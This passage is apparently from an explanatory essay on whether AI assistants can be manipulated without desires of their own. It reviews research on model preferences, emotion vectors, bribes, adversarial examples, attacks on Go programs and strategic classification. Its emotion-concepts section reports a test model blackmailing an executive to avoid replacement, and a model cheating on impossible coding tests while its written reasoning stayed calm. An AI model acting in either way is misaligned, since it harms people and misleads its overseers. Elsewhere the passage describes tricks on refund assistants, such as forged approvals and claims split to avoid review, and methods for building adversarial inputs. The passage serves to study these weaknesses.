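The refund assistant resembles the officer when it accepts a forged receipt. It may resemble the psychiatrist when a customer splits one large claim into several small ones, each below the sum that needs a manager's approval, because it could have every fact right and still have to pay under the rules. Noggle would rather call this "maneuvering" than manipulation, and compares the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. Either way, it doesn't depend on what the target wants. Giving the assistant more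 accurate beliefs would not prevent it, so the shop would have to change its rules.

Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, and does so by exploiting the capacity they use to respond to reasons. This fits the guilt trip on the clerk well, because the customer relies on the clerk's ability to care about other people's troubles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers distinguish many kinds of reasons, so accounts like Renzo's are hard to assess until we know which kind matters.

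The refund assistant's case depends on this choice. If an assigned task can give a system reasons, the shop's rules give the assistant a reason to refuse the customer, and her messages interfere with its response to that reason. If reasons have to come from the target's own ends, the assistant may have none. The shop's rules bind a clerk who doesn't care about the shop, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the clerk agreed to take the job and the assistant did not.

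The table applies these accounts to the three cases, assuming that the customer makes no effort to hide the guilt trip.

| Account | What the target needs | Match under the thermostat | Guilt trip on the clerk | Guilt trip on the refund assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | The ability to notice an influence and allow for it | Not manipulation | Not manipulation if the clerk sees what is happening | Depends on whether the assistant can be aware of the tactic, and whether it is |
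| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Beliefs, desires or emotions that can fall short of an ideal | Manipulation only if the thermostat has beliefs | Manipulation | Manipulation if the assistant gives the plea more weight than it thinks relevant or the rules allow |
| Trickery against self-interest | The same, and interests of its own | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation only if the assistant has interests |
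| Pressure | A motive or goal that makes refusal costly | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation only if refusal conflicts with one of its goals or wants |
| Playing on a weakness | An exploitable flaw | Manipulation, unless "weakness" has a narrower meaning | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Interference with reasons | Reasons for action, and the capacity to respond to them | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation if an assigned task can supply reasons |

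### Who is worked on and who is harmed

A manipulator can use one person to harm another. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello's beliefs and emotions, and Othello murders Desdemona, but the point is easy to overlook because Othello suffers too. When a customer tricks an AI assistant into paying a refund, the assistant may not be harmed at all. It goes on to the next case, while the shop loses the money. If the customer gets the assistant to reveal another customer's address, the trick harms someone who took no part in the conversation.

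The puzzle may be appealing partly because people overlook this. If the assistant wants nothing, that is a reason to doubt that the trick harmed it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the customer manipulated it, because she can use the assistant to harm the shop whether or not the assistant has anything to lose.

The distinction also affects why the trick is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most prominent explanations of why manipulation is wrong are that it harms the target, undermines the target's autonomy, or treats a person as a thing. None of these clearly applies to an assistant that may have no welfare or autonomy, and that the shop already uses as a tool. A better fit is the philosopher Sophie Gibert's argument that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Her critics question whether there is such a right in every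 case involving people, but here the shop has a right to its money, so we can condemn the customer even if nobody can wrong a language model.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk separates the question of what it takes to *be* manipulated from the question of what it takes to manipulate. In his view, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's behaviour is manipulated because Iago violated Othello's claim to the truth. Klenk's definition, as worded, doesn't specify who has to suffer the injustice, so it could cover the refund assistant even if no one can treat the assistant unjustly. The customer treats the shop unjustly, and this injustice helps to explain the refund. Klenk might reject this extension, because his main examples are of people who suffer the injustice themselves.

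### Whether "manipulated" is only a figure of speech

A pilot manipulates the controls of a plane and a violinist manipulates a violin, but neither the controls nor the violin is a victim. Perhaps people who speak of manipulating an AI system use the word only in this sense, and its moral overtones come from a different sense.

Some accounts of manipulation between people seem to support this view. Noggle writes that the word suggests treating the victim "as though she were some sort of object or machine". Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, goes further and makes the metaphor of operating someone like a mechanism part of the concept. If manipulation means treating a person like a machine, it is hard to see how anyone could manipulate a machine. The customer would just be operating the refund assistant dishonestly, as a thief might operate a cash register.

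But a cash register, like a lock, doesn't respond to meaning, whereas the customer may depend on the assistant treating her message as a reason for a refund. Triggering a payment with a meaningless string of characters is much more like pressing a key. So "manipulated" may describe some tricks fairly literally and others only figuratively.

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by philosophers, discusses the reverse problem, whether an algorithm without intentions can manipulate people. In its main example, an engineer builds a system to recommend interesting videos, and the system learns to show extremist propaganda because viewers can't look away. The engineer never intended this, so "the algorithm manipulates people" can't be shorthand for "the engineer manipulates people".

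The philosophers therefore replace the requirement of intention with two conditions. The algorithm's behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency must be part of the reason for the behaviour. The second condition excludes accidental influence. In their example, a man who has recently stopped drinking sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated him, because the effect has nothing to do with why the stranger looks that way.

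The same approach could work for targets. Instead of requiring that the target have desires of its own, we could require that it take in a message's content, weigh it in pursuit of some goal, and go wrong because the manipulator interfered with that weighing. On this definition, someone could manipulate the refund assistant but not a thermostat or a violin. This is only an analogy, though, because the people watching the videos undoubtedly make decisions, and those who think "manipulated" is a figure of speech may deny that the assistant does.

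Someone could accept this explanation of how the trick works and still reserve the word "manipulation" for targets that want something. If an assistant is fooled by a forged receipt, the distinction would be little more than a choice of vocabulary. It would matter more for a guilt trip, because an assistant that really wanted to be liked might give in to other kinds of pressure that an assistant merely imitating human conversation would resist.

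## Whether language models want anything

The puzzle's second premise is that the refund assistant wants nothing beyond its assigned goal. People who study language models disagree about whether this is true. Some hold that the models only predict text or play roles. Others accept that models represent the world but doubt that they have stable aims. Still others find that models have preferences, in the modest sense that a shopper who keeps buying tea prefers it to coffee.

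### Prediction and role play

In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London urges caution about applying words like "believes" to language models. When a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", he argues, it is predicting which words are likely to come next in text that people write, rather than answering a question about the Moon. It does the same when it completes "Twinkle, twinkle", which involves no fact about the world. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. If a bare model has no beliefs about the world, it is hard to see how it could want the world to be one way or another.

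*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains why chatbots nevertheless seem to want things. A chatbot's input usually starts with hidden text describing a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the model continues as that character would. The training text includes many people and fictional machines that fear death, so a chatbot may plead for its life when threatened. On this view, the wish to live is part of the character being played, and nothing actually has that wish.

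Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, it doesn't normally settle on one, and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is unsettled in the same way, and becomes more definite as the conversation goes on. They also say it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that the underlying model isn't a schemer using these characters for its own ends.

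If they are right, a customer who pleads with the refund assistant is helping to shape the character it plays, and may turn a strict clerk into a soft-hearted one. The shop can still be harmed because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, a role-played action has real consequences once the system can send emails or access a bank account.

The role-play view fits some models better than others. Shanahan and colleagues mainly discuss base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training, and they say it is unclear how later training affects the distinction between a model and its characters. The refund assistant has had a lot of later training, all of it meant to produce one character. Also, "it predicts the next word" describes a model's output and its original training objective, but not the internal processes that produce the predictions.

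Shanahan says in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he does not hold that a language model is just a next-word predictor. He is interested in when words like "belief" are appropriate, and he thinks they become more appropriate as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water, for example, while a refund assistant that can look up a courier's tracking record is a little closer to being able to check things for itself.

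### Representations without settled aims

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that prediction can involve more than word statistics. Researchers trained a language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to identify what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes an input. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another test, the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The model handled those games just as well, though it can't have memorised them.

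In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein use this and similar experiments to argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world. An accurate model of the world helps predict what people will write about it, so training to predict text could well produce one.

But a street map represents a town without wanting anything. A system with desires must also be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy them, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for this in language models inconclusive. Agents that write software are the most promising case, because they break a large task into parts, test their code and try something else when a plan fails. On interpretationism, an influential view, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour, and a coding agent seems a good candidate.

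Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons to doubt that language models want anything. The user sets an agent's goal, and the agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last. Its behaviour also reflects pre-training, later training, the operator's instructions and the user's requests, with no clear ranking among them. They think instability may be the most serious problem. If slightly rewording a request changes what a model does, it is hard to say that the model was pursuing any one thing.

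They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires, so a model playing chess wants to win and doesn't care about the poem it wrote yesterday. Or perhaps the varied behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If the second reply is right, a dishonest user could exploit the system's wish to please.

An agent's goals, like the shop clerk's, can be real even though they come from outside. So a coding agent's determination, however strong, is little evidence about whether it has *inherent* desires. A choice that no instruction calls for would be better evidence.

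### Choices between tasks

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for choices of this kind in 20 language models from ten providers. Goldstein helped supervise the project. Many earlier studies had asked models what they would prefer, but Wang and colleagues made each model choose between two tasks and then do the one it chose. They use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and they take no position on whether the models feel anything.

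In one experiment, Wang and colleagues let models choose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other (for example, 40 instead of 20). Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A preference for writing less would lead a model to choose the shorter version of both kinds, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of output, including any written-out reasoning. The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious.

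This gap was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a standard index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason in writing before they answer, and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason this way. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.58 could be due to chance.

A second experiment used 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 artificial ones, which Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. To create these, they let models write freely, then wrote questions that would prompt similar text. In a third experiment, the models chose between realistic work tasks from nine sectors of the economy.

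The results of these two experiments are in Elo scores, a scale best known from chess ratings. Only differences between scores matter. If one option scores *d* points more than another, the model chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a difference of 0, the two options are therefore equally likely to be chosen. The higher-rated option is chosen 76% of the time with a 200-point difference and 97% of the time with a 600-point difference. For a typical model, the highest- and lowest-rated kinds of Quora question were more than 600 points apart. Leisure questions rated highest for nearly every model, and all 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations. Among the work tasks, the models tended to choose professional and technical services and avoid real estate.

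Wang and colleagues also had the models label 514 questions for features such as obscenity, potential for harm, and how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. Questions labeled "high" on this last feature scored 310 points lower on average than otherwise similar questions at the reference level. The formula implies that a model choosing between the two would pick the "high" question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids the awkward question instead of flattering the person who asks it. The refund assistant may also have to give an unwelcome answer, such as "The rules don't allow a refund", but it can't choose to serve a different customer.

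More capable models were also more coherent. On the Quora questions, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of these circular choices. Others may be able to exploit someone whose preferences are circular.

### How far to trust these choices

Some models have a strong position bias, meaning they favour the first or the second option regardless of what it is. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second. The Elo scores correct for this bias, but the counts of circular choices do not.

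When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation between capability and circular choices on the Quora questions weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60, although a second, rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the unfiltered results because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but a habit of picking the first option is weak evidence of what a model wants, so losing the habit is not a sign of stronger desires.

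Forcing a choice can also make a weak preference, or none at all, look definite. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". On abstract comparisons, the models gave one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time. When the models could also decline to choose in concrete dilemmas, the match between the values they stated and the values they acted on fell to around zero or below for many of them. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truth matters more than privacy. Still, Wang and colleagues offered no such option, so some of their models may have been choosing between tasks they were indifferent to.

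Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences "emergent" because ordinary training doesn't obviously explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, for example, so an aversion to it is surprising. But Wang and colleagues had no base models for comparison, so they could not test which preferences began in pre-training. People often write that sorting lists is dull, so a model playing a humanlike assistant might avoid dull work, which is roughly what we would expect if the role-play view is right.

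### Preferences that change with the persona

If models are playing characters, their preferences should change when the character does. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested this on two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They first had each model choose between many pairs of tasks and used the choices to give every task a score. Then they trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. The probe computes

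score ≈ *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns, and *b* is a constant. Gilg and colleagues call *w* the "preference vector". On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with Gemma's actual scores and 0.94 with Qwen's.

The vector also affects which task Gemma chooses. When Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time. Changing activations in this way is called steering.

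They then instructed the model to adopt other personas, including an "evil" one. The evil persona's preferences had a slight negative correlation (−0.15) with the normal assistant's. Yet the probe, trained only on the assistant, still predicted the evil persona's preferences to some extent, with a correlation of 0.24. It scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones for the assistant, but higher for the evil persona. Steering with the same vector strongly changed the choices of all six personas they tried it on.

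These results give the role-play view some support. Preferences depended on the character, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underneath all the characters. But different characters partly share an internal mechanism that represents options as better or worse, so something in the model does evaluate options.

It is less clear that the evaluations amount to desires. Telling a model that it adores cheese makes it favour tasks about cheese, and the probe's scores change to match. People's desires rarely change because a stranger tells them what they adore. If one sentence can give a model a preference, someone trying to trick it may not need to find out what it already prefers.

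### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

People under pressure often act because of an emotion, and researchers at Anthropic have looked for something similar inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues reported finding internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".

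The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged its activations over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that are common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them a characteristic direction, or "vector", for each emotion.

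The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the researchers varied only the stated dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm" vector less so.

The model was also asked which it preferred in pairs drawn from 64 activities, and each activity's Elo score was calculated from these choices. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. These were only stated preferences, since the model did not have to carry out the activities.

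A companion article, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes how steering affected bad behaviour. In one set of tests, the model is an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening "desperate" raised this rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails the executive.

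The same happened with programming tasks that had no honest solution. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the real problem, and subsided once the tests passed. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. Sometimes a model steered towards desperation cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a calm tone isn't good evidence of what is causing a model's behaviour.

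Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that they do not imply subjective experience. They also found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the network's activity the way a mood might. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including the emotions of other people in the conversation.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these findings with what is known about emotions in animals and people, and finds only partial support for calling Claude's patterns emotions. In living things, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's patterns change its output without these wider effects. The brain activity associated with a human emotion also varies, while Claude's patterns are neatly separated.

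These findings show that a model can have an internal state that makes it more likely to break rules under pressure, whether or not it feels the pressure. They don't settle whether Claude wants anything. The researchers changed the state by altering the model's activations, which a customer can't do, but ordinary text also affects it. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read other people's desperate emails.

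### Bribes and threats

If models have preferences, people may be able to manipulate a model by offering it something it likes or threatening it with something it doesn't. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested a popular belief that such promises and threats improve a model's work. They gave five models 198 difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times under each condition. Some prompts promised a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to human resources, shut it down or kick a puppy.

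Overall, neither the bribes nor the threats meaningfully affected accuracy. Accuracy on single questions rose or fell unpredictably, by as much as 36 percentage points. One prompt, about a mother's cancer treatment and a billion-dollar payment, raised one model's score on the engineering questions by almost ten points. A shutdown threat written as an email made two models do worse because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

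This is weak evidence that models don't care about rewards, because even a model that wanted a reward couldn't give an answer it didn't know. The models may also have treated the offers as jokes, and Meincke and colleagues did not first check whether any of them preferred money to no money.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) avoided some of these problems in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or from another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the models that the work was for a competition and that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if it won. The model had ranked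 some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models compared the resulting work without knowing which outcome each piece had been written for.

Leaving out ties, the work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other changes to the prompt had clear effects, so the judges could evidently detect better work:

| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the first kind of work won |
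| --- | --- |
| A preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort against no such plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "you are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Even when they could save 1,000 lives, the models did no better work than when nothing was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman tried letting the models reason first on the essays, but it made no difference. They conclude that these rankings are not desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences would motivate an animal.

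That conclusion is reasonable for the preferences they tested, but another possible explanation is that the models did not believe in the sponsor. The models did poorer work for harmful causes, so they did not simply ignore the promised outcome. This does not establish that they believed it, because training teaches models to be wary of harmful requests whether or not those requests are believable. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the newest frontier models, and their rewards were distant events, while Wang and colleagues found preferences about the work itself. Offering a model an interesting task in return for doing a dull one would test those preferences more directly.

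The table suggests that someone trying to trick the refund assistant would do better to change what it thinks its job requires than to promise it something. But these experiments measured the quality of permitted work, not whether an assistant would make a forbidden payment, so they don't show that pressure fails. The pressure tactics in *TACT-Bench* roughly doubled the assistants' failure rate, and the simulated customers didn't have to find out what the assistants wanted.

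### What this means for the premise

The aversion to tedious work is probably the best candidate for an inherent desire in these studies. The models were not told to avoid such work, and the aversion goes against what developers want from them. But the models in this experiment only had to pick the shorter of two tasks. A model that wanted to avoid tedium might also look for ways to avoid it that nobody had offered. Until experiments show behaviour like that, the aversion could be a real but weak desire, a mere disposition, or part of the character that the model is playing.

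Whether AI systems have desires of their own is therefore contested, and an explanation of how people trick them should not depend on the answer. When the test assistant issued store credit on a forged approval, it may have wanted to help the customer, played a character who wanted to, or wanted nothing. In each case, the forgery could work because the assistant was tasked with settling the customer's claim and treated the approval as real.

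## How altered inputs fool models that only score or classify

People fool fraud filters and other decision models, though few would say these models want anything. So at least one kind of trick works on targets without desires.

Developers make a decision model by fitting a function to examples, such as past transactions known to be honest or fraudulent. The function returns a score for every possible transaction, including many unlike any of the examples, and some of those scores may be badly wrong. An attacker looks for inputs that produce such errors. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered to make a trained model score or classify it wrongly.

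### How tiny changes add up

Take a very simple model that scores product photographs for damage, and suppose the shop pays a refund when the score is high. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ be the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and let each pixel have a weight *w*. The score is

*w* · *x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

A dishonest customer who knows the weights decides to change each pixel by at most *e*, an amount too small to see. To raise the score as far as possible, the customer brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each of these changes pushes the score up, so the total increase is

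*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

With 1,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and *e* = 0.01, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. A photograph of an intact blouse that scored −0.2 now scores 0.8, so a shop that pays at a score of 0.5 or above would pay, though no single pixel has visibly changed.

Random changes of the same size would barely affect the score, because their effects would mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.1 or −0.1, randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.01 would typically shift the score by only about 0.03. A model can therefore work well on blurry or grainy photographs and still fail when somebody chooses the changes deliberately.

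This derivation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the full range raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a deep neural network give it a chosen wrong label. They got one well-known network to label a series of ordinary pictures "ostrich" with changes that people could hardly see. In another test, a network still recognised about half of a set of digits under random noise so heavy that people could barely read them, but it recognised none after much smaller deliberate changes.

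Szegedy and colleagues found that the same altered pictures often fooled other networks, including some that they had trained on entirely different examples. An attacker who can't see a shop's model may therefore be able to fool it by using a different model to alter the picture.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over small distances. If so, an attacker can use the network's slope to work out which way to change each pixel. On a more complex network, this method caused errors on 89.4% of the altered digits, and the network's average confidence in its answers was 97.6%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks are less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, so the sum above, which is exact for a linear model, is only a rough approximation for a deep one.

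### Patterns that people do not notice

The derivation shows how small changes can have a large effect, but not why a model gives weight to patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the model uses these patterns because they help it predict the right label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model uses whatever patterns help, whether or not they are features people would look for, such as ears or a tail.

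In one experiment, researchers took ordinary pictures, gave each a new label at random, and altered the picture imperceptibly until an existing model agreed with the new label. A picture labeled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog. They then trained a new model on these pictures, and it did well on normal ones, even though a person could see no connection between the training pictures and their labels. The model must have learned from faint patterns introduced by the alterations, and the patterns in pictures labeled "cat" must also occur in real pictures of cats.

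Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability "human-centric" because, in their view, the model's reliance on faint patterns is a mistake only by human standards. Their account also explains why one altered picture can fool several models, since models that learn from similar data tend to pick up the same patterns.

Some of the changes contain features that people can recognise, even though they look like noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that different networks produced for the same picture, which removed much of the noise. For a picture of a tree frog, the average contained recognisable frog shapes, and subtracting these from the picture made a network classify it as a chameleon.

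Other researchers think Ilyas and colleagues' account is incomplete or overstated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the faint patterns are, reasoning that a model should be able to learn good general representations from them if they were as useful as ordinary ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks don't use predictive patterns at all. It calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such cases exist, so the dispute is largely about how much each explanation covers.

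### How robust models are now

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter inputs to fool the model during training and teach it the correct labels for them. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate on altered images of digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 image classifiers that had gone through such training. On CIFAR-10, a standard test that uses small pictures of ten kinds of thing, the most robust model labelled 93.6% of normal pictures correctly, and 75.3% when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of the normal pictures right. On ImageNet, a harder test with a thousand categories, the robust models averaged 73% on normal pictures and 47% under a weaker attack. A shop that adopts a robust model may therefore have to accept more mistakes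 about honest customers. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Position* (2025), an essay on research into such attacks, describes progress on small alterations as slow and calls them a "toy" problem compared with securing a language model.

A model that withstands small changes to a picture may still classify pictures very differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another. The average had to be 50%, because one of the two disagreeing models matched each choice. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the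 pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers make mistakes that a child would not. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a more skilful system is harder to fool. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo's assigned goal is to win, and it learned to play by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than any human.

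Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights and could make only legal moves in the games.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

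The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture.

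The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. Its method of beating KataGo doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win.

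KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One of these put a program through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning to beat each other. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old design was causing the weakness. In every case they trained a new attacker:

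| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new variant | 81% | 512 |
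| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final attacker of the nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The variant that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources. But an attacker who can keep adapting has the advantage, and that variant took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat.

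Human players see little difference between the variants, and someone who has learned to defend against one can defend against the others. The programs evidently learned something narrower from their examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to self-play, because training only against an opponent of equal skill and similar style gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions. KataGo was very good at its assigned goal against normal opponents, but that skill did not protect it against play it had never met in training.

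### When applicants change what a model measures

People can fool a decision model without a computer. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that chooses pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who find out can improve their child's chances of admission by buying an attic full of books that nobody will read.

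Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game with two moves. The institution first publishes a rule for accepting people. Each applicant then changes their features from *x* to *x*′ if acceptance is worth more to them than the cost of the change, *c*(*x*, *x*′). The institution wants to judge applicants by their original features, so it has to anticipate the changes.

Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 70, acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and each extra point costs 0.1 to fake. An applicant whose true score is *q* needs 70 − *q* more points, and faking them pays when

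0.1 × (70 − *q*) < 1, or *q* > 60.

So the lender accepts everyone with a true score above 60. It can correct this by raising the threshold to 80. Then only people with true scores above 70 find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, and the lender again accepts the people it wanted.

The higher threshold hurts honest applicants. Someone with a true score of 72 used to get the loan without faking anything, but must now fake eight points, at a cost of 0.8, or be turned away. If faking costs some people 0.2 a point, adding eight points isn't worth it for them, so one of them with a 72 may be turned away while someone with a 71 who can fake points at 0.1 each gets the loan.

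*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that this problem is general. It defines a rule's *social burden* as the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted. If qualified applicants' true scores in the example are spread evenly from 70 to 100, the burden is zero at the old threshold. At the new one, a third of them face an average cost of 0.5, so the burden is about 0.17. Under fairly broad assumptions about costs, Milli and colleagues prove that the social burden rises whenever an institution becomes more accurate by adjusting for gaming in this way. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

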